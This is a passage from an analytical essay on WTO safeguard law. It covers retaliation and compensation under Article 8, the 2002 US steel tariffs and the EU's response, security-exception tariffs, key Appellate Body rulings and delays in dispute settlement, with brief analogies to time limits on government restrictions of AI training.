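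The second argument is right about the procedure, but the EU seems to have given up little. It compensated its partners mostly with shares of a quota that it had just cut almost in half, and it kept the cut. The EU could still lose more if countries without a deal retaliate, or if the Commission has to raise the quota to keep its partners satisfied. So far, the time limit has changed how the EU protects its steelmakers and whom it has to consult, but hasn't reduced the protection. A time limit on restricting AI training could have the same weakness if governments were free to impose the same restriction under another law.

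Steel may be an extreme case, since EU lawmakers regard the industry as essential to defence and many regions depend on it. An EU official said in June that the EU was not considering a similar measure for other industries with the same problem, such as chemicals. In November the Commission opened an ordinary safeguard investigation into the chemicals used to make PET plastic, so any resulting measure will be subject to the eight-year limit.

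## Compensation, retaliation and the price of a longer measure

The EU had to offer its trading partners compensation for its new steel regime because Article XXVIII requires a government to negotiate a permanent tariff increase. Exporting countries may respond to a safeguard with tariffs of their own, but usually not until its fourth year.

### How Article 8 works

A government that wants to impose or extend a safeguard must first offer talks to the main exporting countries. Under Article 8 of the Agreement on Safeguards, it must also "endeavour" to keep the balance of trade commitments about where it was, for example by lowering a tariff on other goods those countries sell. It does not have to succeed, and the talks may fail.

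After 30 days without agreement, an exporting country may begin to retaliate by giving the WTO's Council for Trade in Goods written notice of the trade concessions it intends to suspend. It must then wait another 30 days. The suspension has to be "substantially equivalent" to what the exporter lost. The government that imposed the safeguard can ask the Committee on Safeguards to review whether it is, but the committee only reports its view. The Council could stop the retaliation by disapproving it, but since the WTO normally decides by consensus, the retaliating country would have to go along.

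The three-year bar on retaliation applies only if imports have risen in absolute terms and the safeguard conforms to the Agreement. Suppose the country that raises its bicycle tariff from 5 to 30 percent in January 2027 imports 100 million euros' worth a year, so the extra duty comes to 25 million euros a year. If both conditions hold, exporting countries cannot retaliate until 2030, when they may put duties of similar value on the country's own exports, such as cheese. Loosening the safeguard also reduces the permitted retaliation. If the tariff has fallen to 20 percent by then, the extra duty and the permitted retaliation both fall to 15 million euros a year. A government that kept the tariff for all eight years would face five years of possible retaliation, compared with one year for a four-year measure.

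The deadlines in Article 8 are hard to reconcile. Exporting countries must suspend trade concessions within 90 days of the start of the safeguard, but another rule can bar them from doing so for three years. Read literally, the two rules would often leave them with no right to retaliate. The EU has dealt with this by giving notice early and setting the suspension to start three years later. It is also unclear whether extending a safeguard opens a new 90-day window.

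The Agreement doesn't specify who judges whether a safeguard conforms to it. An exporting country could decide for itself and retaliate at once, at the risk of losing a WTO case over the retaliation. The EU has relied on its own reading of the import figures to decide whether imports rose in absolute terms, but has waited for a WTO ruling on conformity. Under this approach, an unlawful safeguard gets the same protection from retaliation as a lawful one until the ruling.

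### The US steel tariffs of 2002 and 2003

In June 2001 President George W. Bush asked the US International Trade Commission (USITC) to investigate steel imports. Companies with 30 percent of American steelmaking capacity had filed for bankruptcy since 1998. According to *Proclamation 7529* (Bush 2002), the USITC reported in December 2001 that imports of certain steel products were a substantial cause of serious injury or the threat of it. Bush announced tariffs on 5 March 2002, and they took effect on 20 March. The US Trade Representative's office (USTR) compared the tariffs with the USITC's advice in a fact sheet.

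| Product | Advice of the largest group of USITC commissioners | President's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Plate and hot-rolled, cold-rolled and coated sheet | 20% | 30% |
| Hot-rolled and cold-finished bar | 20% | 30% |
| Tin mill products, mostly for cans | Commissioners split evenly on injury | 30% |
| Reinforcing bar | 10% | 15% |
| Certain welded tubes | Tariff-rate quota | 15% |
| Carbon and alloy fittings and flanges | 13% | 13% |
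| Stainless steel bar | 15% | 15% |
| Stainless steel rod | More than 15% | 15% |
| Stainless steel wire | Commissioners split evenly on injury | 8% |
| Slab, which mills roll into other products | 20% above a quota close to 2000 imports | 30% above 5.4 million short tons |
| Duration | 4 years | 3 years |

The president exempted Canada, Mexico and other free-trade partners, along with developing countries that sold little steel to the United States. He could also exclude particular products, with a first round of requests in the 120 days after the proclamation and further rounds each year.

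He set higher tariffs on the largest products than the USITC had advised, but for a shorter term. The fact sheet attributes the three-year term to the strength of the tariffs. That term also meant the measure would end just as exporters gained the full right to retaliate, regardless of any WTO ruling.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation establishing additional customs duties on imports* (2002) valued the affected EU exports at no less than 2,407 million euros a year and the American duties on them at 626 million euros, an average rate of 26 percent. The Commission then drew up two lists of American goods.

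The first list rested on the claim that imports of certain flat steel products had not risen in absolute terms, so the bar didn't cover them and the EU could retaliate over them from 18 June 2002, 90 days after the tariffs began. Those products accounted for 377 million euros of the duties. The list put a 100 percent duty on citrus fruit, apples, rice, T-shirts, trousers, stainless steel, spectacles, shotguns, furniture and pens. The Commission described these as products "of particular relevance to the United States". Most American citrus fruit came from Florida, the state that had decided the 2000 presidential election, though the proposal gives no political reason for choosing it.

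The second list would have replaced the first and covered the whole 626 million. It was much longer, with duties mostly of 30 percent on goods ranging from fruit juice and shoes to yachts and photocopiers. It was to start on 20 March 2005, or on the fifth day after a WTO decision against the American tariffs if that came sooner. Since the tariffs were due to expire on 20 March 2005 anyway, the second list would have had a practical effect only if a ruling came first.

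The EU adopted the plan as Regulation 1031/2002, with the same totals, and notified the WTO on 14 May, according to International Law Group's *Economic Sanctions*. The Commission's draft of 19 April already stated that the EU had given notice on 17 May and that the Council for Trade in Goods had not disagreed, so the Commission evidently expected no objection.

The EU didn't use the first list straight away. According to SteelOrbis' *EU establishing retaliatory tariffs on US goods*, the Commission was to report on its talks with the United States by 19 July and settle the duties by 12 October, taking into account any compensation and any product exclusions of real economic value. Washington could thus compensate the EU with exclusions, which also saved American steel buyers money. The first list seems never to have taken effect.

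The EU meanwhile imposed its own steel safeguard, its first safeguard in ten years, to keep out steel diverted by the American tariffs. Agence Europe's *Details of EU's safeguard measures* (2002) reported planned duties of 14.6 to 26 percent on 15 categories of steel, once imports exceeded a normal level of about 11 million tonnes a year. EU sources promised that the measure would not last a day longer than the American one. Other steel exporters now faced both safeguards, so countries outside the dispute bore part of the cost of the American one.

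The EU challenged nearly every stage of the American case at the WTO, including the basic conditions for a safeguard, the investigation, the finding of injury and the extent of the tariffs, according to the European Commission's page on the dispute, *WT/DS248*. The Commission considered victory certain, according to CMS Law-Now's *EU to introduce customs duty hikes of up to 100 percent* (2002). It had some reason to, because WTO panels had ruled against American safeguards all six times they had examined them (Bower, 2002, *EU foreign ministers back European Commission proposal to retaliate against US steel*).

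The WTO's appeal judges ruled against the tariffs in November 2003, which removed the EU's reason to wait. The EU threatened sanctions of 2.2 billion dollars from mid-December, and Japan and South Korea said they were considering retaliation too, according to PBS NewsHour's *President Bush Lifts Steel Tariffs to Avert Trade War* (2003). The 2.2 billion is probably the value of the American goods the EU would have taxed, not the duties themselves, since a 30 percent duty raises 626 million euros on about 2.1 billion euros' worth of goods.

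Bush lifted the tariffs on 4 December, more than 20 months after they began and about 15 months early. The European Commission then proposed repealing the retaliation regulation.

Bush said that the tariffs had achieved their purpose and that economic circumstances had changed, and he did not cite the threat of retaliation. In the statement printed with *Proclamation 7741* (2003) in the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, he congratulated the industry on regaining its competitiveness. But the Trade Act's test for ending a safeguard early also refers to changed economic circumstances, so he had a legal reason to use those words whatever his motive. Steelmakers' finances may well have improved, which would explain why he was able to lift the tariffs, but the threat of retaliation very probably explains why he did so within a month of the ruling and days before the sanctions were due.

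The case also shows how little an unlawful safeguard can cost the country that imposes it. The United States kept the tariffs for 20 months, apparently without EU retaliation. At the Commission's rate of 626 million euros a year, the duties on EU steel would have come to about 1 billion euros, though exclusions and lost sales must have reduced the amount actually paid. The United States did not have to refund any of it, and the ruling only allowed the EU to retaliate from then on.

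### Why an exception might need a price

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models why governments would write an exception into a trade deal and then require any government that uses it to give something up.

The model has two countries that trade one good, with one firm in each. Each government cares about consumers, tariff revenue and its own firm's profits. It weights the profits by the firm's political influence, which changes at random from one period to the next. Each government knows its own firm's current influence but not the other firm's, and neither can predict future influence. Each would gain by raising its tariff while the other kept to its promised tariff, but both lose if both raise tariffs, so they face a prisoner's dilemma that repeats indefinitely.

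Without an exception, the threat that holds the deal together is that one breach ends it for good. Let B be the most a government could gain from a breach, in the period of greatest political pressure. Let P and N be what it expects per period with the deal and without it, and let d be the weight it puts on the next period compared with this one. The deal survives only if

B < (P − N) × d / (1 − d)

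If the deal is worth 1 unit a year and d is 0.9, the right-hand side is 9. A single year in which breaking the promise is worth 10 will then end the deal, however well it worked in other years.

Rosendorff and Milner add a third option, in which a government raises its tariff, pays a penalty and returns to the deal in the next period. Suppose that staying in the deal is still worth 9 and the penalty is 4. The government keeps its promise when a tariff increase would be worth 2. When the increase would be worth 6 or 15, it raises the tariff, pays 4 and comes back. With a penalty of 0.5, it would use the exception nearly every year, and the deal would do little to restrain its tariffs. With a penalty of 12, it would never use the exception, and it would leave for good when an increase was worth 15.

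In the model, the two governments agree on the penalty before they start trading. Because they are identical, they want the same penalty, one high enough to discourage routine use of safeguards but low enough that paying it is always better than leaving the agreement. The international body tells each government whether the other has paid, but it doesn't have to enforce anything.

Rosendorff and Milner think the old GATT made safeguards too burdensome to use. An exporter could demand compensation for an Article XIX safeguard and retaliate if it got none, so governments turned to "voluntary" export limits and anti-dumping duties, which were less burdensome. They used Article XIX only 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but imposed anti-dumping measures over two thousand times after 1970. On this account, the three-year bar on retaliation was a deliberate attempt to reduce the burden and bring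 governments back to the official exception.

Safeguard use rose afterwards, from about three a year under the old rules to about seven a year from 1995 to 2023, based on the WTO's count of 213. The model predicts an increase, but this one can't be attributed to the compensation and retaliation rules alone, because the WTO also had many more members than the early GATT and the Agreement banned export limits at the same time.

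The paper also leaves out the Agreement's two conditions on the bar when it says that injured exporters can no longer legally retaliate for the first three years. In the 2002 case, the EU claimed that the bar had never applied to 60 percent of the duties.

The model assumes a single penalty for each period of use, so it can't show whether a penalty that starts at zero and jumps in the fourth year is better than a constant one. It also assumes that the pressure in one period is independent of the pressure in the next, so a government can expect to return to normal. *The Evolving Design of Flexibility* (2016), a chapter by the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc, similarly argues that trade exceptions of this kind are temporary because they respond to shocks that people think will pass. But world steel overcapacity persisted, and a government under lasting pressure has to bear the penalty year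 after year or find another way out, as the EU did.

The safeguards model also depends on a trading partner that loses from the exception and can demand compensation or retaliate. A government that limited AI training by its own companies might have no such partner, because foreign developers would probably gain from the limit.

### Has anyone been paying?

Pelc has challenged the idea that compensation and retaliation are what prevent governments from abusing safeguards. *Flexibility in International Agreements*, Helfer's survey of the research on treaty exceptions, summarizes Pelc's finding that safeguards became more common over the GATT years while compensation and retaliation declined steeply, until they "came to play a trivial role". The system didn't collapse, even though most safeguards led to neither.

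Something else must have restrained them, and Pelc argues that it was the conditions for using a safeguard. A government has to show that its situation fits the exception, for instance by proving serious injury, and other members can dispute the claim. Helfer gives the 2002 steel tariffs as an example.

Rosendorff and Milner disagree with Pelc even about how often governments used Article XIX, reporting slightly less use after 1984 than before. They could also answer that retaliation is rare because a credible threat of it keeps governments from using the exception in cases where they would face it. But this defence is hard to reconcile with Pelc's evidence, because the governments he studied did invoke the exception and still rarely compensated their trading partners or faced retaliation.

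A second possible reply is that the penalty in the model can take many forms. Rosendorff and Milner include the trouble of proving injury and the political difficulty of restructuring an industry. If having to prove injury is a penalty, then so are Pelc's conditions, and the two sides disagree less than they seem to. But this makes the theory much harder to test, because almost any obstacle would then count as a penalty.

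Pelc's explanation assumes that some country is willing to bring a case, that there are judges to decide it, and that losing has consequences. All three held in the steel case, where the United States faced retaliation. The EU had claimed a right to retaliate over 377 million euros since June 2002, but the tariffs stayed. A ruling alone would have left the United States free to delay. The tariffs ended once the EU had both a ruling and a list of goods ready, so the case is poor evidence for either explanation on its own.

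Pressure at home may matter as much as pressure from abroad. Some human rights treaties let a government suspend certain rights in an emergency. Helfer and two colleagues compared such suspensions with states of emergency around the world from 1976 to 2007. Stable democracies with strong courts and voters who could remove the government were the most likely to use the exception. They generally stated how long the suspension would last and which rights it covered. Governments with weak courts tended not to say which rights they had suspended, and to keep the suspension going for several years. No foreign country was penalizing any of these governments. With safeguards, the people who pay at home, mainly buyers of the protected product, may not notice the cost.

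The Agreement also makes governments wait before reimposing a safeguard on the same industry. Economists Bagwell and Staiger offer an explanation for this rule, based on their study of trade deals in which a government knows how much political pressure it faces and its partners don't. They argue that a government that uses a safeguard today gives up the chance to use one during the waiting period, so it has a reason not to exaggerate a minor problem. This works even if partners receive no compensation and don't retaliate. It does depend on the government having no good substitute for a safeguard, and the EU had one.

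### When the government denies that it is a safeguard

Since 2018, who can retaliate, and when, has depended on what counts as a safeguard. In March of that year the United States imposed new tariffs on steel and aluminium, citing national security. It holds that the tariffs fall under Article XXI of the GATT, which lets a member protect its essential security interests, and that the Agreement's time limits and retaliation rules therefore do not apply.

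The EU still treated the tariffs as safeguards and reused its plan from 2002. In a notice to the WTO, the European Union (2018) reserved the right to apply a first list of duties from 20 June 2018. A second list would follow on 23 March 2021, three years after the tariffs began, or on the fifth day after a WTO ruling against them if that came earlier. The first list was tied to steel products whose imports, in the EU's view, had not risen in absolute terms. EU exports of those products were worth 2.83 billion euros in 2017, according to the EU's retaliation regulation (EUR-Lex). A 25 percent tariff on that amount would be about 700 million euros a year. The EU began charging its own duties in June 2018.

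If the tariffs were safeguards, exporters could retaliate within three months against any that didn't follow an absolute rise in imports, whereas if they were security measures, an exporter would have to win a WTO case first, which can take years. The exporters called the tariffs safeguards and the importing country called them security measures, so each side's legal argument also served its interests.

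The exporters argued that the tariffs worked as safeguards because they restricted imports to help a struggling domestic industry, with no claim that the exporters had traded unfairly. The United States relied on Article 11.1(c) of the Agreement on Safeguards, which excludes measures taken under other parts of the GATT.

In *Turkey – Additional Duties*, a case that the United States brought against Türkiye's retaliation, a WTO panel agreed with the United States that the Agreement on Safeguards did not apply to the US tariffs, because the United States had taken them under a different GATT provision. Türkiye therefore couldn't rely on Article 8 to justify its own duties. That reading follows the wording of Article 11.1(c) closely, but it lets a government avoid the Agreement's rules on compensation and retaliation by citing another article, even if the measure affects exporters in much the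 same way. Whether the other article justifies the measure has to be decided in a separate case.

Since the ruling, several members have continued to request consultations under the safeguard rules and to notify plans to suspend concessions in response to US tariffs. At the Committee on Safeguards on 27 April 2026, the United States replied that these members had no basis for doing so, because it maintained the tariffs under Article XXI. India argued that the tariffs' characteristics made them safeguards, Freight News reported. Brazil and China spoke of the wider effects on the trading system and supply chains. Brazil and India said they would keep watching the tariffs closely.

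India's argument is the one the EU used against the United States in 2018. The law firm Blomstein has since suggested that exporters could use it against the EU's steel regulation. The EU now relies on the exclusion it resisted then. Unlike the United States, the EU offered its partners compensation, but a panel that looked only at which article a government had cited would side with both the EU and the United States.

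Rosendorff and Milner's model predicts that governments will choose the least burdensome exception available. In 1994 negotiators made safeguards less burdensome to use and banned one of the less burdensome alternatives. They did not change the security exception. A government that uses it owes exporters no compensation, sets its own end date and faces no fourth year in which exporters gain the right to retaliate.

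## How disputes and committee review enforce the limits

An exporter's right to retaliate against a safeguard depends partly on whether the safeguard follows the Agreement, which the WTO checks in two ways. The Committee on Safeguards can find only procedural faults, but a panel, a small group of experts who hear a single dispute, can rule the whole safeguard unlawful. Panels have ruled against almost every safeguard that exporting countries have challenged. But the rulings usually take years, and the losing government doesn't have to pay back the duties it has collected.

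### What the committee can find

Article 12 of the WTO Agreement on Safeguards requires a government to notify the Committee on Safeguards "immediately" at each main stage of a case. If it does not, any other member may report the measure.

Under Article 13, an affected exporting country may ask the committee whether a government followed the Agreement's procedures when it imposed a safeguard. The committee then reports its finding to the Council for Trade in Goods. Its mandate doesn't cover whether imports actually rose or hurt the industry, and it can't order a government to do anything. Any member may join the committee, and the WTO normally decides by consensus, so the government that imposed the safeguard could probably block a finding against itself.

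Panels can also rule on procedure, including whether a country notified the committee "immediately". In *US – Wheat Gluten*, which the European Communities won in 2000, the United States had notified the committee of its investigation 16 days after opening it and of its injury finding 26 days after making it. The WTO's appeal judges held that both notices were late, but accepted a five-day gap for the decision to apply the safeguard. In a later case against India, a panel accepted gaps of six and eight days. The limit therefore seems to lie between eight and 16 days.

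India was also more clearly at fault for notifying the committee late. It put a provisional duty on hot-rolled steel on 14 September 2015 and gave notice on 28 September, although the Agreement requires notice beforehand. Japan could have asked the committee for a finding on this straight away, but it got one from a panel in November 2018, eight months after the safeguard had ended.

### How a dispute works

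Disputes over safeguards go through the WTO's ordinary procedure under Article 14. The exporting country first asks for talks. If the talks fail, it asks the Dispute Settlement Body, in which all members sit, to set up a panel. The defending government can block the first request but not the second. Türkiye obtained a panel on the EU's steel safeguard this way in August 2020, as Raja (2020) reported in *Panel to examine EU safeguard measures on steel products*.

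The panel reviews the national authority's published report, without investigating the industry again, and decides whether the authority gave a reasoned and adequate explanation. The panel report in the Indian case, WTO's *India* (2018), sets out how earlier judges defined this task. A panel may neither substitute its own judgment for the authority's nor simply defer to the authority. It must reject the authority's explanation if that explanation looks inadequate beside another plausible explanation of the facts. New arguments that the government makes to the panel don't count.

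A government can lose a safeguard dispute because its officials wrote a poor report, even if imports did injure its industry. It can sometimes comply with the ruling by writing a better report.

A panel that finds a violation recommends that the government bring its measure into line with the rules. The recommendation applies only to the future, so importers who have already paid an unlawful duty normally get nothing back. Canada did refund its steel surtaxes under Article 6, but that article covers only provisional measures that fail the full investigation. A company held back for three years by an unlawful limit on AI training would likewise have no remedy for those years if a court could only lift the limit from then on.

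### The rulings that shaped the conditions

The Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal, decided its first two safeguard cases on 14 December 1999. The European Communities had brought both.

*Argentina – Footwear* set the standard for what counts as an import surge. Argentina had compared shoe imports at the start and end of a five-year period and found an increase, although imports had been falling since 1993. The judges held that an authority has to look at the trend over the whole period, and that the increase must be recent, sudden, sharp and significant enough to cause or threaten serious injury. Argentina had also exempted its partners in Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, which *Mastering a Two-Edged Sword* (Chaisse, Chakraborty and Kumar, 2015) cites as an example of possible discrimination between suppliers.

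The other case, *Korea – Dairy*, concerned a quota on milk powder mixtures. Korea lost because its authorities hadn't properly examined every injury factor that the Agreement lists. It did win a point on the size of the quota, since the judges held that a government has to give a specific justification only if the quota is below average imports over the last three representative years.

In *US – Wheat Gluten*, the Appellate Body rejected the panel's view that imports alone must be enough to cause serious injury. It required a genuine link between the imports and the injury, without attributing damage from other causes to imports. The United States still lost, for two reasons. Its trade commission hadn't properly considered how much the industry's own new capacity had contributed to the injury. The commission had also counted Canadian imports when it looked for injury, but the president then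 exempted Canada from the safeguard.

In *US – Lamb*, brought by Australia and New Zealand, the main question was who belongs to the injured industry. The US commission had included farmers who raise and feed live lambs along with the companies that produce lamb meat. The Appellate Body ruled that the imported product was meat, so only producers of meat or of directly competing products counted. A government therefore can't find injury by adding struggling suppliers to an industry that is doing well.

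*US – Line Pipe*, a Korean complaint about steel pipe, concerned how strong a safeguard may be. The judges held that a government may restrict imports only enough to address the injury that imports caused. The United States had also failed to exempt small developing-country suppliers. It changed the measure after discussing it with Korea and left too little time for new talks.

By early 2003, panels had completed seven cases on safeguards, and no panel had found the challenged measure consistent with WTO rules (Hu 2003, *Dispute Settlement Practice on Safeguard Measures Under the WTO*). Governments had notified 40 definitive safeguards by October 2002, and exporters probably challenged the ones that cost them most or looked legally weakest, so these rulings don't show that most safeguards are unlawful.

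### The unforeseen developments test

Article XIX allows a safeguard only if imports have surged "as a result of unforeseen developments". The only ruling on this test before 1995 came in 1951, when Czechoslovakia challenged a US safeguard on women's fur felt hats. Fashion had shifted to special finishes such as velours. The working party accepted that American negotiators couldn't reasonably have foreseen the scale and length of that shift when they promised a lower tariff.

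The 1994 Agreement doesn't mention unforeseen developments, so Korea and Argentina argued in the two 1999 cases that the test no longer applied. The panels agreed, but the Appellate Body did not, partly because Article 11 requires safeguards to conform with Article XIX. An authority therefore has to show in its published report that something unforeseen happened and that it was logically connected to the rise in imports.

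*‘Unforeseen Developments’ Before and After US* (Zhou and Fang, 2023) covers eleven disputes in which a panel reached a conclusion on the test, and the government passed in only one.

| Dispute | What the authority did about unforeseen developments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US – Lamb; US – Line Pipe; US – Washers | Made no findings | Failed |
| Argentina – Preserved Peaches | Named events, such as an exceptional Greek harvest, without explaining why they were unforeseen | Failed |
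| Dominican Republic – Safeguard Measures | Named China's WTO entry and two free trade deals, with no explanation | Failed |
| Ukraine – Passenger Cars | Showed only that the rise in imports was unforeseen | Failed |
| Indonesia – Iron or Steel Products | Named the 2008 financial crisis and a switch from wood to light steel, with no explanation | Failed |
| US – Steel Safeguards | Analysed the Asian and Russian crises, but didn't connect them to each steel product | Failed |
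| India – Iron and Steel Products | Analysed world overcapacity, but left gaps on suppliers, products and timing | Failed |
| US – Solar Products | Wrote a ten-page supplemental report | Passed |
| EU – Steel | Analysed overcapacity and other countries' trade barriers, but gave too little evidence of the connection | Failed |

In seven of the ten failures, the authority ignored the test or barely addressed it. The USITC was silent partly because American law didn't require it to consider the question at the time of the early cases.

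Under the peaches ruling, a government can't justify a safeguard just by showing that it didn't expect imports to rise. It has to identify the events that made them rise and explain why its negotiators couldn't have expected those events. This distinction also counted against Ukraine.

### Why the solar safeguard passed

The United States started its safeguards on solar products and washing machines both in February 2018. The USITC investigated both industries, but the two safeguards had different outcomes at the WTO.

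In the solar case, the US Trade Representative asked the USITC on 27 November 2017 to identify any unforeseen developments, according to USTR's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary* (2021). A month later, the USITC found that American negotiators hadn't foreseen that China would support its solar manufacturers in ways that contradicted its WTO commitments, or that the resulting overcapacity would largely serve export markets. They also hadn't foreseen that Chinese companies would expand production in other countries after the United States put anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties on solar products from China.

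China objected that the report didn't name the policies or explain why nobody could have foreseen them. The panel held on 2 September 2021 that the USITC could rely on its earlier anti-subsidy decisions, which had considered those policies. It also noted that China hadn't disputed some of the developments. USTR's *WTO Panel Rejects China’s Solar Safeguard Challenge* (2021) describes this as the first successful defence of a general safeguard before a panel. The United States had already won a case over tyres, but under special rules for Chinese imports that have since expired.

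In the washing machine case, which South Korea brought, the USITC had made no findings on unforeseen developments. The United States argued that it could raise the matter for the first time before the panel, but the panel rejected that argument in early 2022.

The supplemental report seems to have made much of the difference, but the panel in the solar case was also unusually lenient. Zhou and Fang argue that earlier panels would have demanded the evidence in the report itself, and that the USITC gave almost no evidence linking Chinese companies' factories in Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and South Korea to the rise in American imports. The United States claimed to the panel that nobody had foreseen the scale and speed of China's effort. That claim wasn't in the supplemental report, so under the usual rule it came too late.

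The South China Morning Post reported that China told other members the ruling sent an "erroneous and dangerous signal" and would lead to abuse of safeguards. China had an interest in the outcome, but Zhou and Fang share its concern.

### Is the test too strict?

The law professor Alan Sykes made the best-known case against the WTO's approach in a 2003 article, *The Safeguards Mess*. He thought that the unforeseen developments test should no longer apply, and that nobody could apply it coherently. A government may have made a tariff promise decades ago, and it is hard to know what its negotiators expected. Sykes also objected to asking whether imports caused an injury. Imports rise because something else has changed, such as foreign costs or domestic demand, so in his view it makes little sense to treat them as a separate cause.

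The US government went further and complained that the rulings made it nearly impossible to impose a safeguard. *Some Quick Reactions to the WTO Panel Report on U.S* (2021), a trade law blog post published the day the panel reported, pointed out that the US government's own success in the solar case casts some doubt on that.

Zhou and Fang answer that the negotiating record doesn't show that governments meant to abolish the test. A 1989 draft required the increase in imports itself to be unforeseen, rather than the events that caused it, and later drafts dropped that requirement. Mexico proposed adding unforeseen developments explicitly, and nobody took up the idea. But the chairman of the negotiations commented that the new agreement would not amend Article XIX.

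Mexico's failed proposal fits Sykes's account better, since governments that wanted to keep the test could easily have written it in. But Article 11 supports the Appellate Body, and a treaty's wording normally outweighs its drafting history.

Zhou and Fang also argue that the test isn't unreasonably hard. They say most governments failed because they hardly tried, and the others could have filled the gaps with more data. They are right about most governments, but authorities made a serious attempt in four cases (US steel, India, the EU and US solar). Only US solar passed, and Zhou and Fang think that ruling was too lenient, so by their own standard no government has yet met the test.

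The same four cases suggest that unforeseen developments, the requirement that worried Sykes, have been easier to show than their link to imports. The panel accepted each time that the developments were unforeseen. Negotiators in 1994 knew about steel overcapacity, for instance, but the panel on the EU's safeguard accepted that they couldn't have expected its unprecedented scale. The three failures were over whether the developments had led to the increase in imports. The EU had mainly shown that the two happened in the same period, and the panel asked for evidence that the developments had caused the increase.

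Zhou and Fang add that the passage of time doesn't make everything unforeseeable. China made energy a priority in its 1986 five-year plan and made solar power a priority in the late 1990s, so negotiators, who discussed its entry to the WTO until 2001, could have foreseen its solar industry. This is a fair point about solar power, but panels have accepted an unexpected scale as enough to make a development unforeseen, and over thirty years most developments will have reached a scale that someone didn't expect.

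The economist James Hartigan, whom Chaisse and colleagues quote, had the opposite worry from Sykes, that the conditions were too complex and subjective to restrain governments at all. The time disputes take gives his view some support.

### How long a ruling takes

The table compares how long ten challenged safeguards lasted with how long exporters waited for the last WTO report on each. Both periods start from the first month of protection, including any provisional measure.

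| Safeguard | In force | Months in force | Last WTO report | Months from start to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, dairy | March 1997 – May 2000 | 38 | December 1999 | 33 |
| Argentina, footwear | February 1997 – February 2000 | 36 | December 1999 | 34 |
| US, wheat gluten | June 1998 – June 2001 | 36 | December 2000 | 30 |
| US, lamb | July 1999 – November 2001 | 28 | May 2001 | 22 |
| US, line pipe | March 2000 – March 2003 | 36 | February 2002 | 23 |
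| US, steel | March 2002 – December 2003 | 21 | November 2003 | 20 |
| India, hot-rolled steel | September 2015 – March 2018 | 30 | November 2018 (panel only) | 38 |
| US, solar products | February 2018 – February 2026 | 96 | September 2021 (panel only) | 43 |
| US, washing machines | February 2018 – February 2023 | 60 | February 2022 (panel only) | 48 |
| EU, steel | July 2018 – June 2026 | 95 | April 2022 (panel only) | 45 |

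In the six older cases, exporters waited 27 months on average for a ruling, including the appeal, while in the four recent cases they waited almost 44 months for the panel ruling alone.

Governments ended three of the ten safeguards early after losing disputes. Korea ended its measure about nine months early, and the United States ended its lamb measure about eight months early and its steel measure about 15 months early. The safeguards on footwear, wheat gluten and line pipe ran for their full three years. A government that plans a three-year safeguard can therefore expect to keep it for most or all of that time, even if it breaks the rules. The EU responded to its 2022 loss by amending its steel safeguard, which stayed in force until the eight-year limit.

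The exporting countries caused some of the delay. Japan waited 15 months to complain about India's duty. China held talks with the United States over solar products in October 2018 but did not ask for a panel until July 2019, according to Third World Network. If Japan had complained in the first month and the case had taken just as long, the panel would have reported in the summer of 2017, while importers were still paying the duty.

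### India: ruling on a safeguard that had ended

India's safeguard on hot-rolled steel coil started as a provisional duty of 20 percent. The definitive measure followed on 29 March 2016, day 198 of the provisional duty, so there was no gap like the one in 2025. The duty then fell in steps to 18, 15 and 10 percent and ended on 13 March 2018. The Dispute Settlement Body had set up the panel in April 2017, so the measure expired while the case was running.

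India argued that a ruling would serve no useful purpose. The first aim of WTO disputes is usually to get an unlawful measure withdrawn, and India's measure had already ended. India didn't intend to extend it and couldn't easily reimpose it during the waiting period. Japan replied that the waiting period would eventually end. It also argued that if panels refused to rule on expired measures, governments could adopt unlawful safeguards that nobody could effectively challenge, since all safeguards are temporary.

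The panel decided to rule even though the safeguard had expired. The safeguard had been in force when the panel began, and no earlier panel had dropped an entire dispute because a measure expired during the proceedings. Japan still wanted a ruling, and India still claimed it had done nothing wrong. The measure could also still have effects, because Indian customs officials had two years to claim unpaid duties, or five in cases of fraud.

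Some earlier panels had declined to rule on measures that expired before the panel was established, so an exporter that wants to challenge a very short safeguard has to act quickly. Japan's panel was established 104 days after Japan first asked for talks. At that pace, an exporter facing a 180-day measure would have about two and a half months to decide whether to ask for talks.

The EU and Australia, which took part as third parties, raised the more basic question of whether the duty was a safeguard at all. India had promised to charge no more than 40 percent on this steel. The EU argued that the new duty was an ordinary tariff and suspended none of India's promises, and Australia argued similarly. If they had been right, the Agreement's time limits wouldn't have applied. The panel disagreed and treated the duty as a safeguard, as both India and Japan did.

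The panel then found against India on most points, including the surge, the injury and the causal link. India's report gave no data on steel production in Japan and South Korea, even though most of the rise in imports came from those two countries, which had free trade agreements with India. The authority blamed the rise on world overcapacity and the fall of the Russian currency.

Japan had also claimed that the safeguard lasted longer than necessary. The panel did not rule on that claim because it had already found enough other violations. Panels have done much more to define the conditions for starting a safeguard than to decide how long one should last. But the EU, the UK and the United States all ended their long safeguards within the eight-year limit without a panel's order, probably because a fixed limit is easier to apply than a test of whether a safeguard is still necessary.

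The panel recommended that India correct the measure only to the extent that it still had effects. This couldn't restore the sales Japanese steelmakers had lost. The ruling may have influenced India's later conduct, though one case can't show that it did. In 2015 India notified its provisional duty two weeks late, but in 2025, when it again put a provisional duty on flat steel, it notified the WTO 25 days in advance.

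### Appeals to a body that cannot sit

India appealed in December 2018, and Japan appealed against other parts of the report. In January 2019 the United States argued in USTR's *U.S. Third Participant Submission* (2019) that the panel had been right to rule on an expired safeguard. In February the Appellate Body reported that it couldn't staff the case for some time because it had only three judges left for all the appeals filed since October, according to the WTO case summary reproduced in antidumping.vn's *Dispute Settlement DS518* (2016).

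The Appellate Body has seven seats and needs three judges to hear an appeal. The United States accused it of overreach and blocked new appointments. It stopped working on 11 December 2019, as Business Standard reported. By August 2020, 121 members were asking to fill six vacancies, and the United States blocked the request again.

A losing government can still appeal. Members can't adopt the panel report until the appeal ends, so it binds no one until then. The US government still listed the Indian case as pending in February 2025. China's appeal in the solar case, its first to the empty court, was still pending in June 2026, four months after the safeguard ended. An appeal can also delay retaliation. In 2018, the EU scheduled its second list of tariffs on American goods to start after three years or upon a WTO ruling, and a ruling under appeal might not count.

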